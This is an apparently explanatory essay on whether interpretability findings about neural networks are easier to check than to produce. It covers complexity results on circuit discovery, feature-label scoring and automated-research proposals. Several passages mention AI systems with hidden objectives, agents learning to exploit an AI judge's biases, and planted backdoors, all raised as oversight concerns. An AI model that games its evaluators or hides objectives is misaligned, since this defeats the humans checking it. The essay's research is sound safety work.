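# Whether interpretability findings are easier to check than to produce

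## The premise and what "easier to check" means

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by what happens inside it. Some proposals for making advanced AI safe would hand this work to AI systems before other kinds of safety research, on the ground that findings are much easier for people to check than to produce. Whether that is true depends on the finding and on the meaning of "easier", a word that writers on the subject use in several ways.

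### Four kinds of claim about a network

A neural network turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output through layers of simple numerical units called neurons. A neuron's activation is the number it computes on a given input. Researchers can record every activation and overwrite any of them. Overwriting an activation to see how the output changes is called an intervention. Ablation removes an activation, usually by setting it to zero or to its average. Patching replaces it with the value it had on another input. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike, then co-leader of OpenAI's team on aligning superhuman AI, told Filan that this access was like having a perfect brain scanner.

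As Leike said in the same interview, the difficulty is that a single neuron usually helps represent many concepts, and each concept is spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the space of activations, or occasionally single neurons, whose activity seems to represent something. A common tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reconstruct the first network's activations from a large set of directions, using only a few at a time.

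Claims about these objects differ in how much they cover. A label briefly describes what activates a feature or neuron, or how it affects the output. A circuit claim is that specific components of the network are responsible for a particular behaviour. A whole-mechanism claim is that a given algorithm is the full explanation of a behaviour, with nothing important missing. An absence claim is that the network contains no mechanism of a certain kind.

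| Kind of claim | Running example | One finding that would refute it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Label | This neuron responds to text about Canada | A passage about Canada that leaves the neuron silent |
| Circuit | These components complete "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary" | With the rest of the network ablated, they pick the wrong name |
| Whole mechanism | This small network adds hours on a clock face by turning them into angles and adding the angles, and nothing else in it matters to the answer | An hour sum on which the network and the angle method disagree |
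| Absence | This language model has no hidden objective | One demonstration that it pursues one |

A single counterexample would refute any of the four claims, but confirming them is harder. Leike described to Filan a proper test for the Canada neuron, which comes from OpenAI's own work: write passages about Canada and see whether the neuron fires on all of them, write passages about similar things and see whether it stays quiet, then edit a passage and see whether the neuron switches off. This settles a local claim about the passages somebody wrote, but the global claim covers every passage anybody could write. Confirming the clock-face claim also requires accounting for everything else in the network, and for the claim about hidden objectives, the checker has nothing to examine.

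### Why interpretability first

The general argument comes from Leike's *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), which holds that evaluation is easier than generation in many domains, including alignment research. If so, AI systems can produce the research and people can spend their time judging it. His examples include logic puzzles, spectator sports and smartphones, which buyers can compare without being able to build one. For research, he cites an experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in which separate committees reviewed the same papers. A paper takes perhaps a thousand hours to write and about twelve to review, yet the committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time.

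That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on 62.5% of them. Two committees can also make the same mistake. Leike claimed only that the principle holds for the task of getting a paper into NeurIPS, and he listed cases where it fails. For example, anyone can write their own signature more easily than they can authenticate it. Evaluation may also become much harder when somebody has built the thing to deceive. He left open whether reviewing code is easier than writing it if the reviewer isn't allowed to run it.

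He also made an argument that is harder to dismiss. If alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, he argued, a human who solved the problem could not convince anyone else, and purely human research would be in trouble too. But flawed arguments can also persuade people, so convincing others does not show that a solution is right.

A proposal from 2025 turns the general claim into a concrete scheme for interpretability. It would train AI agents to invent interpretability methods and reward them by automatic scoring, using tasks that meet three conditions. The answer must be expensive to predict from the network's outward behaviour, cheap to validate, and in principle quicker to reach with knowledge of the network's insides. One such task is to predict which of several training examples would improve the network most. Another is to estimate how well it could perform on some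 problem under the best possible prompt. The reward has this form:

`R = E_t [ R_t ( E_x [ I(x, t, v) ] ) ]`

Here *I* is the interpretability method, *v* is the analysis of the network that the method prepares in advance without knowing the task, *t* is a task, *x* is an input from that task, *R_t* is the score on the task, and *E* is an average. The agent that develops the method works on one set of tasks and never sees the set used for scoring. A separate agent attempts each held-out task twice, once with the prepared analysis and once without. The reward increases with how much the analysis improves the agent's answers and how much computation it saves, not counting the computation used to prepare it. The proposal estimates that about 25 tasks would be enough.

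In this proposal, "cheap to validate" means that each additional method takes little work to check once the right answer is known. Finding out which training example helps most may take a brute-force search, training on each one in turn. The proposal accepts this because researchers only need to run the search once and can then score any number of methods against the answer. That saves work for someone comparing thousands of methods, but not for someone who wants to know whether one claim about one network is true.

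The scheme also rewards something different from what the premise requires. It rewards methods that help to predict behaviour, so a method could earn the reward with wrong feature labels, provided its numbers are useful. The proposal's forecast of what success would look like includes a similar possibility. It gives 5% to a full decompilation of the network, 35% to the discovery of structures that account for much of its performance, and 25% to a collection of task-specific predictors that offer people no systematic insight.

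The proposal's other stated limits matter for the claims at the far end of the table. The scoring must not rely on an AI judge, because under heavy optimisation the agents would learn the judge's biases. According to the proposal, structures found this way are unlikely to expose a model scheming towards a long-term goal if that goal extends well beyond the length of the training inputs. It also suggests games in which one team plants a backdoor and another looks for it. These games have a known answer, but they cover only flaws that somebody thought to plant.

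### Easier in what sense

Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* defines the asymmetry as the fact that some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. His examples include solving a sudoku and writing the code behind a site like Instagram. Checking a completed sudoku shows conclusively whether it is correct, whereas a few minutes of clicking can show that a website loads but miss a security hole that remains for years.

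"Easier" can refer to several quantities, including computation, human hours and skill. The 2025 proposal uses computation as its measure, while the NeurIPS comparison uses human hours. These can move in opposite directions. An automatic test that runs a large model over millions of passages may use more computation than writing the label did, but no human time. Skill also matters, because a check that takes an expert ten minutes may be impossible for anyone else, however long they spend on it. Leike told Filan about preliminary trials in which people who could not code tried to find faults in code with an AI assistant's help, and they did not know what questions to ask.

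The remaining quantity is the check's error rate. A false acceptance is a wrong claim that passes the check, and a false rejection is a right claim that fails it. Suppose an AI system writes 100 labels, of which 20 are right, and a quick check passes 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Then 18 right labels and 24 wrong ones pass, so a label that has passed is still more likely to be wrong than right. If we instead keep only the labels that pass four such checks, and the checks err independently, about 13 right labels and fewer than one wrong one should remain. Each remaining label is then about 95% likely to be right.

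This takes four times as much work and discards seven good labels, which somebody must produce again. It also works only if the four checks err independently. If they all miss the same kinds of mistake, most of the 24 wrong labels may pass all four.

The generator-verifier gap is how much more work it takes to produce a correct claim than to check one to a stated level of confidence. The level must be stated because a check that passes everything takes no work, which would make the gap trivial to show. How much confidence is enough depends on the consequences of a mistake. A wrong label on the Canada neuron wastes a few hours of someone's time, but a wrong assurance that a model has no hidden objective could lead a company to release the model.

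### Measurements on other tasks

Researchers had begun measuring such gaps on other tasks before anyone proposed relying on one to automate interpretability. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models at OpenAI to write summaries of a text (the generator), judge whether a summary contains a flaw (the discriminator), and describe the flaw in words that a person can check (the critique). They then compared these abilities in pairs. If the discriminator outperforms the generator, the model can detect when its own answers are poor. If the discriminator outperforms the critique, the model has information about flaws that its critiques leave out.

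The models and numbers are long out of date, but one of the experiments is still instructive. Human labellers wrote summaries, none longer than a paragraph, with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw, and other labellers looked for faults. They found the planted flaw 27% of the time working alone and 45% of the time with eight model-written critiques. They had no time limit, and their instructions were to keep going until they would cover every possible criticism at least 90% of the time. Even with help and unlimited time, they missed more than half of the planted flaws.

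Larger models wrote better critiques, but Saunders and colleagues saw no clear trend of critiques catching up with discrimination. Leike thought the gap between the two was surprisingly small, but found it worrying that it did not shrink with model size. The team also ran four synthetic tasks, including addition and alphabetizing words, which they chose partly because critiques are easier to evaluate there than answers. That choice is sensible for studying critiques, but it means these tasks cannot serve as evidence that evaluation is easier in general.

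Later results vary with the task. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models grade the individual steps of their own solutions to difficult mathematics problems, and compared their grades with those of human annotators. Each model graded a larger share of steps correctly than it had got right when solving. A grader that approved every step would score exactly the solving rate, so only the margin above that rate is evidence of an ability to check. On factual questions, *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that models robustly verify better than they generate, but only within a certain range of exposure to the facts in training, and it cites other work in which models generate better than they verify. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) offers a reason for such reversals. When a question has many correct answers, a producer needs to find only one of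 them, while a checker must be able to judge whichever answer it is given.

### The objection, and a position in between

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that people get the intuition that checking is easier than solving from the problems computer scientists call NP. These are roughly the problems whose solutions are easy to check, so they don't show that checking is easier in general. His counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, meaning one that eventually stops running. Anyone can write such a program, but no procedure can decide for every program whether it halts.

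A good reply in the comments under the post was that if you ask for a program that halts and receive one whose halting is unclear, you can send it back and ask for a plainer one. Similarly, it is very hard to tell whether software has a security hole but usually easy to confirm one that somebody has pointed out, so AI systems that point out holes are useful. Leike made the same case for AI assistants in an interview with Wiblin, saying that confirming a suggested bug takes far less effort than finding all the bugs. Wentworth replied that an adversary will look for work that fools the checker, and that such work will not look like a borderline case. Another commenter observed that fixing one reported fault after another never gives you reason to believe there are none left.

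For interpretability the reply has a limit that it does not have for software. A checker who dislikes an obscure program can demand a clearer program. A checker of a claim about a trained network can demand a narrower claim or better evidence, but the network stays as it is. If its mechanism is tangled, a true and complete account of it may be tangled too. The part about pointing out faults carries over well, since a passage about Canada that leaves the neuron silent is quick to confirm, whoever found it. (How hard such cases are to find in the worst case is a matter for complexity theory.)

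In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth traced much of his disagreement with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to whether verification is generally easy, because someone who thinks it is will also think that delegating work is generally viable.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes a position between the two. He sorts research by how people evaluate it. In some fields, they watch a number, such as a model's error on a test. In what he calls normal science, they weigh experiments, predictions and mathematics, and they have a fairly good record of reaching agreement. In conceptual research, where his main example is philosophy, they can only think and argue, and their record is much weaker. He is optimistic about automating experimental alignment research and more worried about automating the conceptual kind.

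Carlsmith treats interpretability as mostly easier to check than to produce. His examples of empirical alignment research include a circuit analysis tested by intervention and a study of whether auditors could detect hidden objectives in language models. Researchers can manipulate a network more freely than a biologist can manipulate a cell, and their experiments run at computer speed. His view seems right for the Canada neuron and for the circuit that picks "Mary", where a doubtful checker can always run another test.

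It is less clear for the hidden objective. When somebody has planted one, an audit is an ordinary experiment with a known answer. But if nobody has and the auditors find nothing, they have to argue that their search was thorough enough to conclude that there is no hidden objective. Carlsmith himself considers assembling such evidence into a case that a system is safe to be partly conceptual work.

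## What complexity theory says about finding and checking circuits

Complexity theory studies how the work of solving a problem grows with its size. It treats finding an answer and checking one as separate problems, so it can directly test whether interpretability findings are easier to check than to produce. Its hardness results hold for every method, including any that an AI system might invent.

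### "There is" and "for all"

A problem is in the class P if an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Running a network on one input is an example, since doubling the number of connections roughly doubles the work.

The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" has a short certificate that anyone can check in polynomial time. These questions are about whether something exists, such as a set of at most 50 neurons that produces the network's output on a given sentence without the rest of the network. Finding such a set may require trying a huge number of candidates, but to check a proposed set, one only has to run those neurons alone and compare the result with the network's output.

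The class coNP contains "for all" questions, such as whether these 50 neurons match the network on every possible input. One input where they differ is a short certificate for a "no" answer. A "yes" answer generally has no short certificate, and the obvious way to check it is to try every input.

Some questions combine the two forms. Those in the class Σ₂ᵖ have the form "there is ... such that for all ...". An example is whether the network contains a set of 50 neurons that matches the whole network on every input. Even if someone names the right set, the checker still has to answer a "for all" question. Questions in the class Π₂ᵖ have the form "for all ... there is ...", such as whether every set of fewer than 50 neurons fails to match the network on some input.

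A problem is hard for a class if an efficient solution to it would yield an efficient solution to every problem in the class. It is complete if it also belongs to the class. The hardness results below assume that these classes differ, which almost all theorists believe but nobody has proved.

Wentworth objected that people take their intuitions about checking from NP. For circuits, we can now ask which claims have a form that makes them easy to check.

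### The cost of finding a circuit and of checking one

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, answered this for multi-layer perceptrons, plain networks in which each layer of neurons feeds the next. They define a circuit as a subset of the neurons and the connections among them. They stated each thing a researcher might ask for as a formal problem, which they call a query. Like the claims about the Canada neuron, a query can be local, covering only given inputs, or global, covering every possible input. It can also be bounded, asking for a circuit of at most a given size, or unbounded, with no size limit. They also distinguish a minimal circuit, which has no smaller part that does the same job, from a minimum circuit, which is the smallest in the network that does it.

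Their central query is to find a sufficient circuit, meaning neurons that reproduce the network's output when everything else is deleted. Without a limit on size this is trivial, because the whole network is a sufficient circuit. With a limit, the local version is NP-complete. To see why it is hard, consider the problem of deciding whether a party includes four guests who all know one another. This can be turned into a network with one input neuron, one neuron per guest, one neuron per pair of acquaintances and one output neuron. A pair's neuron fires only if both guests' neurons fire, and the output fires only if at least six pairs do. The network then contains a sufficient circuit of 12 neurons (the input, the output, four guests and six pairs) exactly when four guests all know one another. A computer can try every combination of four guests, but no known method stays efficient as the group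 gets larger. An efficient method for finding sufficient circuits would solve the party problem efficiently too.

The table lists the computational complexity of finding a circuit and of checking one separately. Adolfi and colleagues proved the entries for finding. The entries for checking follow from the definitions, except for the last, which they also proved.

| What the researcher asks for | Finding it | Checking a proposed answer |
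| --- | --- | --- |
| Neurons that respond to one concept, on given inputs | Polynomial | Polynomial, with the same runs of the network |
| Quasi-minimal sufficient circuit, local | Polynomial | Polynomial: run it with and without one neuron |
| Sufficient circuit within a size limit, local | NP-complete | Polynomial: run it on the given inputs |
| Sufficient circuit within a size limit, global | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | In coNP: must hold for every input |
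| Few neurons whose ablation changes the output, local | NP-complete | Polynomial: ablate them and run the network |
| Few neurons whose patching produces a target output, local | NP-complete | Polynomial: patch them and run the network |
| The same ablation and patching queries, global | NP-hard, at most Σ₂ᵖ | In coNP: must hold for every input |
| Few neurons that overlap every sufficient circuit, local | NP-hard, at most Σ₂ᵖ | In coNP: must hold for every sufficient circuit |
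| Assurance that no small subset of a given group matters, local | Nothing to find | coNP-complete |

The local queries for sufficient circuits, ablation and patching best fit the idea that findings are easier to check than to produce. Finding an answer is NP-complete, but a checker can confirm one with a few runs of the model. However, the claims cover only the inputs tested.

When the claim covers every input, finding a circuit becomes harder, and checking one can no longer be done in polynomial time unless NP equals Σ₂ᵖ, which theorists believe is false. Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding such a global circuit is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. If somebody could check a proposed circuit in polynomial time, the circuit would be a short certificate, and the finding problem would also be in NP.

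They argue that this separation partly explains "interpretability illusions", in which a circuit matches the network on a test set and then fails on other data. Much of this can be explained by the simpler fact that agreement on a test set doesn't imply agreement elsewhere, however hard or easy the global check is. The complexity result also rules out an efficient general procedure for checking whether the agreement holds on all inputs.

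Gnostic neurons, such as the Canada neuron, respond to a single concept. Given a set of inputs that contain the concept and a set that don't, the query is to find neurons whose activation reaches a threshold on every input in the first set and stays below it on every input in the second. A researcher runs the network once on each input, records every neuron and picks out those that qualify. Checking a proposed neuron takes the same runs. Finding and checking both take little computation, and nearly the same amount, so an easy check doesn't by itself show that finding was hard. Someone must also choose the concept and sort the inputs before the search can begin.

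The last row of the table is a small-scale absence claim, namely that deleting any few neurons from a named group leaves the output unchanged. A checker can try every subset of the group, at most 1,024 for ten neurons and about a billion for thirty. The work depends mainly on the size of the group and only mildly on the size of the network, so the claim can be checked as long as the group is small.

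Adolfi and colleagues show that the hard queries about sufficient circuits remain hard in general even when the network has few layers, inputs or outputs, or the circuit is small. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one, and tolerating occasional random errors doesn't help either.

Adolfi and colleagues found one useful relaxation, which they call a quasi-minimal circuit. It is a sufficient circuit with at least one known breaking point, a neuron whose removal changes the output. To find one, put the neurons in any order and delete them one after another, which gives a series of networks. The full network gives the right output and the empty one does not, so at least one deletion in the series must break it. Repeatedly halving the series finds such a deletion in about ten tests for a thousand neurons, and checking the result takes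 two tests. However, all the other neurons in the circuit may be superfluous. Adolfi and colleagues think that an existing algorithm by Conmy and colleagues, which removes components one at a time if the effect is small, gives interesting results because it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits.

### Four meanings of "minimal"

Researchers usually want small circuits because they are easier to understand, so a circuit claim often includes the claim that nothing in it is superfluous. How much that adds to the cost of checking depends on what "superfluous" means. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example small enough to work by hand. The network takes two bits, x1 and x2, and has six nodes:

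`v1 = x2,  v2 = v3 = x1,  v4 = v5 = x1 XOR x2,  v6 = x2 XOR x2 = 0`

The network's output is the XOR of all six, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Equal pairs cancel, so it outputs x2. A circuit is faithful here if the XOR of its nodes equals x2 on all four possible inputs.

The full six-node circuit is quasi-minimal because removing v1 breaks it, even though v6 contributes nothing. The circuit {v1, v2, v3} is locally minimal because removing any single node breaks it. But v2 and v3 cancel each other, so removing both leaves v1, which is faithful alone. A circuit is subset-minimal if removing any set of its nodes, whatever the size, breaks it. {v2, v4} is an example, because x1 XOR (x1 XOR x2) is x2 and neither node is enough alone. The smallest faithful circuit is {v1}, which Hadad and colleagues call cardinally minimal.

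Suppose somebody proposes the circuit {v1, v2, v3} and a checker tests each claim about it by trying every case. The counts below follow from the definitions and exclude runs of the full network. The last column gives the number of circuits to try for a circuit of 20 nodes in a network of 100.

| Claim about the circuit | Circuits to try | Evaluations for {v1, v2, v3} | Circuits to try, 20 nodes of 100 |
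| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It is faithful | The circuit itself | 1 × 4 = 4 | 1 |
| It is locally minimal | The circuit without each node in turn | 3 × 4 = 12 | 20 |
| It is subset-minimal | Every smaller part of the circuit | 7 × 4 = 28 | 1,048,575 |
| No smaller faithful circuit exists | Every smaller set of nodes in the network | 22 × 4 = 88 | About 1.7 × 10²⁰ |

These are upper limits, because the checker can drop a rival circuit as soon as it gives a wrong answer. The last two claims about {v1, v2, v3} are false, and anyone who suspects v1 can refute both with four evaluations. If they were true, no single test would prove them, and the checker would have to eliminate the rivals one by one or find an argument that covers them all.

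Adolfi and colleagues show that the local query for a minimal circuit within a size limit is NP-complete. This result does not imply that a given circuit's minimality is easy to check. Every sufficient circuit contains a minimal one, so a sufficient circuit within the limit proves that a minimal one exists, even if it has superfluous neurons itself. Confirming that this circuit is minimal is a separate "for all" question. Ruling out every sufficient circuit below a given size is the complement of an NP-complete question, so it is coNP-complete.

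Finding a locally minimal circuit can take many more tests than checking one. Hadad and colleagues' procedure repeatedly tries removing components until every remaining one matters, which can take a number of faithfulness tests proportional to the square of the network's size. For a network of 100 nodes, that is on the order of 10,000 tests, while checking a circuit of 20 nodes takes 21.

Hadad and colleagues also identify a condition, monotonicity, that makes the stronger claims easier to establish. A test of faithfulness is monotonic if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. With such a test, a single pass of removals finds a subset-minimal circuit. Checking that a circuit is subset-minimal also takes fewer tests, 20 instead of a million, because if some smaller part of the circuit were faithful, the circuit minus some single node would be faithful too. The XOR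 network violates the condition, since {v1} is faithful and {v1, v2} is not. Hadad and colleagues prove that the condition holds for certain tests that require agreement over whole ranges of inputs and patched values. A neural-network verifier can certify this agreement, but doing so takes much more computation than sampling.

Under the same condition, a producer can sometimes also certify that no smaller circuit exists. A blocking set is a group of components from which every faithful circuit must include at least one. If someone presents seven blocking sets, no two of which share a component, every faithful circuit must contain at least seven components. In experiments on small image classifiers, the lower bound that Hadad and colleagues computed from blocking sets sometimes equalled the size of the circuit they had found, which proved that circuit was the smallest possible. So a "for all"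 claim can be easy to check when the network has the right structure and the producer supplies the right evidence.

### Whether the worst case matters

Hardness results show that no efficient method works on every network, but researchers only need methods that work on the networks people train. Those networks aren't trained to find mutual acquaintances at a party, and most are transformers, the architecture behind current language models, rather than plain perceptrons.

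Adolfi and colleagues have a good reply to the objection about architecture. Transformers contain multi-layer perceptrons as a main component, so the results bear on any search for circuits at the level of single neurons in those perceptrons. Their reply to the objection about worst-case analysis is weaker. They say that too little is known about real networks to justify further assumptions, and that experiments suggest worst-case analysis captures a lower bound on real-world complexity. They grant that trained networks might have a structure that makes the general queries easy, but think the evidence so far is against it. The experiments they cite show existing methods disagreeing with one another or finding unfaithful circuits. Either hard problems or poor methods would produce that pattern, and a worst-case result cannot by itself show how hard the queries are for a typical trained network.

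Adolfi and colleagues see reason for optimism about their local NP-complete queries, because these translate efficiently into satisfiability, the standard NP-complete problem, which existing solvers handle reasonably well in practice. The global query for a sufficient circuit has no such efficient translation.

The difference between local and global claims also appears in a network-sized problem that nobody designed to be hard. In *Less Is Harder Than More*, a preprint about inputs rather than circuits, Simas (2026) asks which parts of an image a fixed digit classifier needs to keep all its predictions. Each image has 16 blocks, each with four possible values. The classifier needs only 11 blocks to keep its predictions on 510 held-out images, but 15 to keep them on all 4¹⁶ (about 4.3 billion) possible combinations. For each of the four additional blocks, a pair of inputs shows that the classifier's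 prediction depends on it.

Simas proves that checking whether an input variable can be removed is, in general, coNP-complete when the system is given as a compact logic circuit. Yet he settled the question for this classifier without going through all 4.3 billion input combinations. The classifier has the structure of a decision tree, which divides the combinations into regions with one prediction each, so he only had to compare regions. A large neural network doesn't come with a list of such regions.

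Much of the difficulty also comes from demanding exact agreement everywhere, which researchers seldom need. Adolfi and colleagues leave approximate agreement in the network's output for future work. A weaker claim would be that a circuit disagrees with the network on at most 1% of inputs from some known source. If the true rate is higher, 300 random inputs from that source will reveal a disagreement with at least 95% probability, whatever the size of the network. Ruling out a rate above one in a million with the same confidence takes about three million inputs. This kind of check therefore needs few inputs for ordinary behaviour but many for rare behaviour, and it gives no guarantee about inputs from a different source, such as those an attacker would choose.

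### Short explanations for surprising facts

If structure can make a "for all" claim checkable, it matters whether such structure always exists when the claim is true. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies the theory of AI alignment, has a conjecture about this. It starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. The reason must also be short to be useful to a checker. *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons* (2024) illustrates this with Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. If it failed for some number with a thousand digits, going through all the smaller primes would prove the failure, but the proof would be exponentially longer than the statement. The paper therefore proposes a weaker principle, under which the proof must be reasonably efficient.

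Eric Neyman set out the Alignment Research Center's own version of the no-coincidence principle in *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025). It concerns reversible logic circuits, which here turn 3*n* bits into 3*n* bits and never give the same output for two different inputs. The property P(C) holds for a circuit C if no input ending in *n* zeros gives an output ending in *n* zeros. P(C) has the same form as an absence claim about a model, such as that no input containing a certain trigger produces a forbidden output.

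For a circuit that behaves like a random shuffle, the property would be an outrageous coincidence. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in *n* zeros, and each has a chance of 2⁻ⁿ of hitting a forbidden output, so the probability that none does is roughly

`(1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n)`

With *n* = 10, about a million inputs each have a 1 in 1,024 chance of being a hit, so one would expect about 1,024 hits. The probability of none is less than 1 in 10⁴⁴⁴. A circuit that flips every bit obviously has the property, because it turns the zeros at the end into ones.

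The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time checker V that takes a circuit and a short string of advice, such that for every circuit with the property, some advice makes V accept, and for 99% of random circuits, no advice does. The second condition covers only 99% of random circuits because deciding whether a circuit has the property is coNP-hard. If V had to reject every circuit without the property, whatever the advice, the conjecture would imply that NP equals coNP, which most theorists reject.

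V would therefore accept some circuits that lack the property. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of circuits that leave the first *n* bits unchanged and thoroughly scramble the rest. By the same arithmetic, about 37% of these circuits have the property, and V must accept all of them. If the advice that persuades V is that the first *n* bits stay the same, V will also accept the 63% that lack the property. Acceptance would mean that the property is no longer surprising, which is weaker than proof that the circuit has it. The 99% figure also applies only to random circuits, so it doesn't limit errors on trained networks or on circuits designed to fool V.

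The evidence for the conjecture is thin so far. In a later comment, Neyman reported experiments with small reversible circuits, generated by a method a reader had suggested, in which the reason for the property was evident from looking at the circuit. However, small circuits are unlikely to have the property for an obscure reason. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) show that wide networks with random weights give nearly independent outputs exactly when the function each neuron applies is nonlinear and averages zero on normally distributed input. They propose such networks as a setting for the conjecture in place of random logic circuits, which would bring it closer to machine learning.

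Even if the conjecture is true, it concerns only whether explanations exist and whether an algorithm can check them. It does not imply that anyone can find them, and the Alignment Research Center does not expect people to understand them. In the center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, Paul Christiano called finding explanations the natural candidate for the main technical risk of the center's plan. He had some intuition for why it should be possible to define explanations and to check whether one accounts for a particular instance of a behaviour, but he had no simple intuitive story for why it should be possible to find them.

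A proof about a circuit can be short and easy to check but practically impossible to find from the circuit alone. Suppose someone takes a logic circuit that outputs 1 on every input and scrambles it so that its workings are unreadable. According to *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody who sees only the scrambled circuit can tell it from one that outputs 0 on a single hidden input, so they can't prove that it always outputs 1. The person who scrambled it could still prove that it does by handing over the original and a record of the steps.

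A neural network differs in that its training can be observed, and Christiano's hope depends on that. If an explanation needs no more parameters than the model, a search could build it up alongside the model during training, using no more computation than the training does. He admits that this isn't quite plausible as it stands. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by simple rules, perhaps 200 bits describe the rules, but explaining some regularity may require describing a particular pattern of 250 cells. He replies that such a pattern matters only if it appears often enough when the model runs, so a search that uses as much computation as the model should find it too. He conjectures that finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding and running the model. He had neither a clear counterexample nor a strong argument that the conjecture holds in the worst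 case.

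## Scoring feature labels at scale: cost and accuracy

A feature label is the smallest of the four kinds of claim. Language models have written millions of labels, and other language models have scored many of them, so the resources needed to write and check a label are on record. Checking a label usually takes more computation than writing one, but having a model do it saves human time if people are willing to trust the score.

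### Simulation scoring

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller language model, and to score the labels. GPT-4 first receives passages on which a neuron fires strongly, with the activation beside each token (a word or part of a word), and writes a short label. It then receives the label and a set of passages without activations, and simulates the neuron by predicting its activation on every token. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations over all the tokens in the set, computed by a program. A score of 1 means the two rise and fall exactly in proportion, and 0 means they have no linear relation.

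Suppose the set is a single passage of six tokens, and the Canada neuron has two rival labels.

| | We | drove | from | Ottawa | to | Boston |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Simulated from "text about Canada" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Simulated from "names of cities" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

To score the Canada label, subtract each row's average from its entries, multiply the real and simulated rows token by token, and add up the products. This gives 70. The sums of squared differences from the average are 66 for the real row and 83.3 for the simulated one, so the score is

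`r = 70 / √(66 × 83.3) = 0.94`

For the city label, the same calculation gives 50 / √(66 × 133.3) = 0.53, because the simulation wrongly predicts activity on "Boston". If the passage ended in "work" instead, both labels would score 0.94. The scores can differ only if the passage includes a city outside Canada.

OpenAI reported that over 1,000 of the neurons, or roughly one in 300, had labels scoring at least 0.8. The vast majority scored poorly, and people still wrote better labels than GPT-4 did. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) sampled 400 neurons from the full set and found an average score of 0.160. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) audited the 0.6% of neurons that GPT-4 rated as well explained, and found that even their labels were far from accurate in predicting when the neurons fire.

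Simulation also favours labels that are too broad. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". A simulator given the label "the word stop" could predict activity on every "stop" and still get a high correlation.

Researchers now mostly label the features of sparse autoencoders, and they usually score the labels with a test simpler than simulation. In SAEBench, a common benchmark for sparse autoencoders, a model writes a label from examples and then uses it to predict which passages in a new set activate the feature. The score is the share of correct predictions (*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, 2025). Researchers still sometimes use simulation, for example to choose the best of several candidate labels.

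### Detection and fuzzing

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) argues that a label for a sparse autoencoder's feature should mainly help a reader tell the passages that activate the feature from those that don't, because the feature is inactive on nearly all text.

In detection, the scoring model reads the label and five passages at a time and decides whether the feature fires anywhere in each passage. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model decides whether they fit the label. With the Canada label, it should accept a mark on "Ottawa" and reject one on "drove". When Paulo and colleagues gave features random labels, both scores were about 0.51, the same as guessing. Real labels typically scored about 0.75.

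The two tests catch different mistakes. One feature of Google's Gemma 2 9B model fires on verbs in sentences like "This is needed because", and its label described verbs that link a subject to additional information. The label scored 0.9 on fuzzing because the marked verbs fit it. It scored only 0.43 on detection because many sentences contain such a verb and the label doesn't narrow them down. Fuzzing can also miss errors about exactly where a feature activates. A label about web addresses scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation, where a model had to predict which parts of an address activate the feature.

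Both tests usually draw their inactive passages at random, and that makes them lenient. Few random passages contain the word "stop" at all, so the overly broad label in EleutherAI's example would rarely be caught out. (Finding harder passages takes a deliberate search for counterexamples.)

A label's score also depends on which passages the model is given when writing it. A model given only the strongest activations described one feature as a buffer, something that separates or protects, and the label's detection score was 0.74. When given a wider sample, it added zones, cushions and colloquialisms such as "buff" and "Buffy", and the score rose to 0.93. For another feature, the wider sample lowered the score from 0.89 to 0.54. The label changed from a clear one about food, often leftovers, to a vague one about prepositions and articles.

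### Labels for what a feature does

Some features are easier to describe by their effect. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the network produce words associated with reputation, although no simple description fits the text that activates it. For such features they proposed intervention scoring. The network writes some text normally and some with the feature amplified, and a second model estimates how probable the label is after reading each:

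`S = E[ log p(label | amplified text) − log p(label | normal text) ]`

Here *p* is the second model's probability for the label, and *E* is an average over prompts. If amplification makes the label ten times as probable, the score is about 2.3. A strong enough intervention can make the output trivial to describe, so comparisons are fair only between interventions that change the network's predictions by the same amount. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores, so a feature with a low fuzzing score may still have a simple description. But intervention scoring doesn't test what activates a feature, and amplifying a feature may produce effects that it never has at its normal strength.

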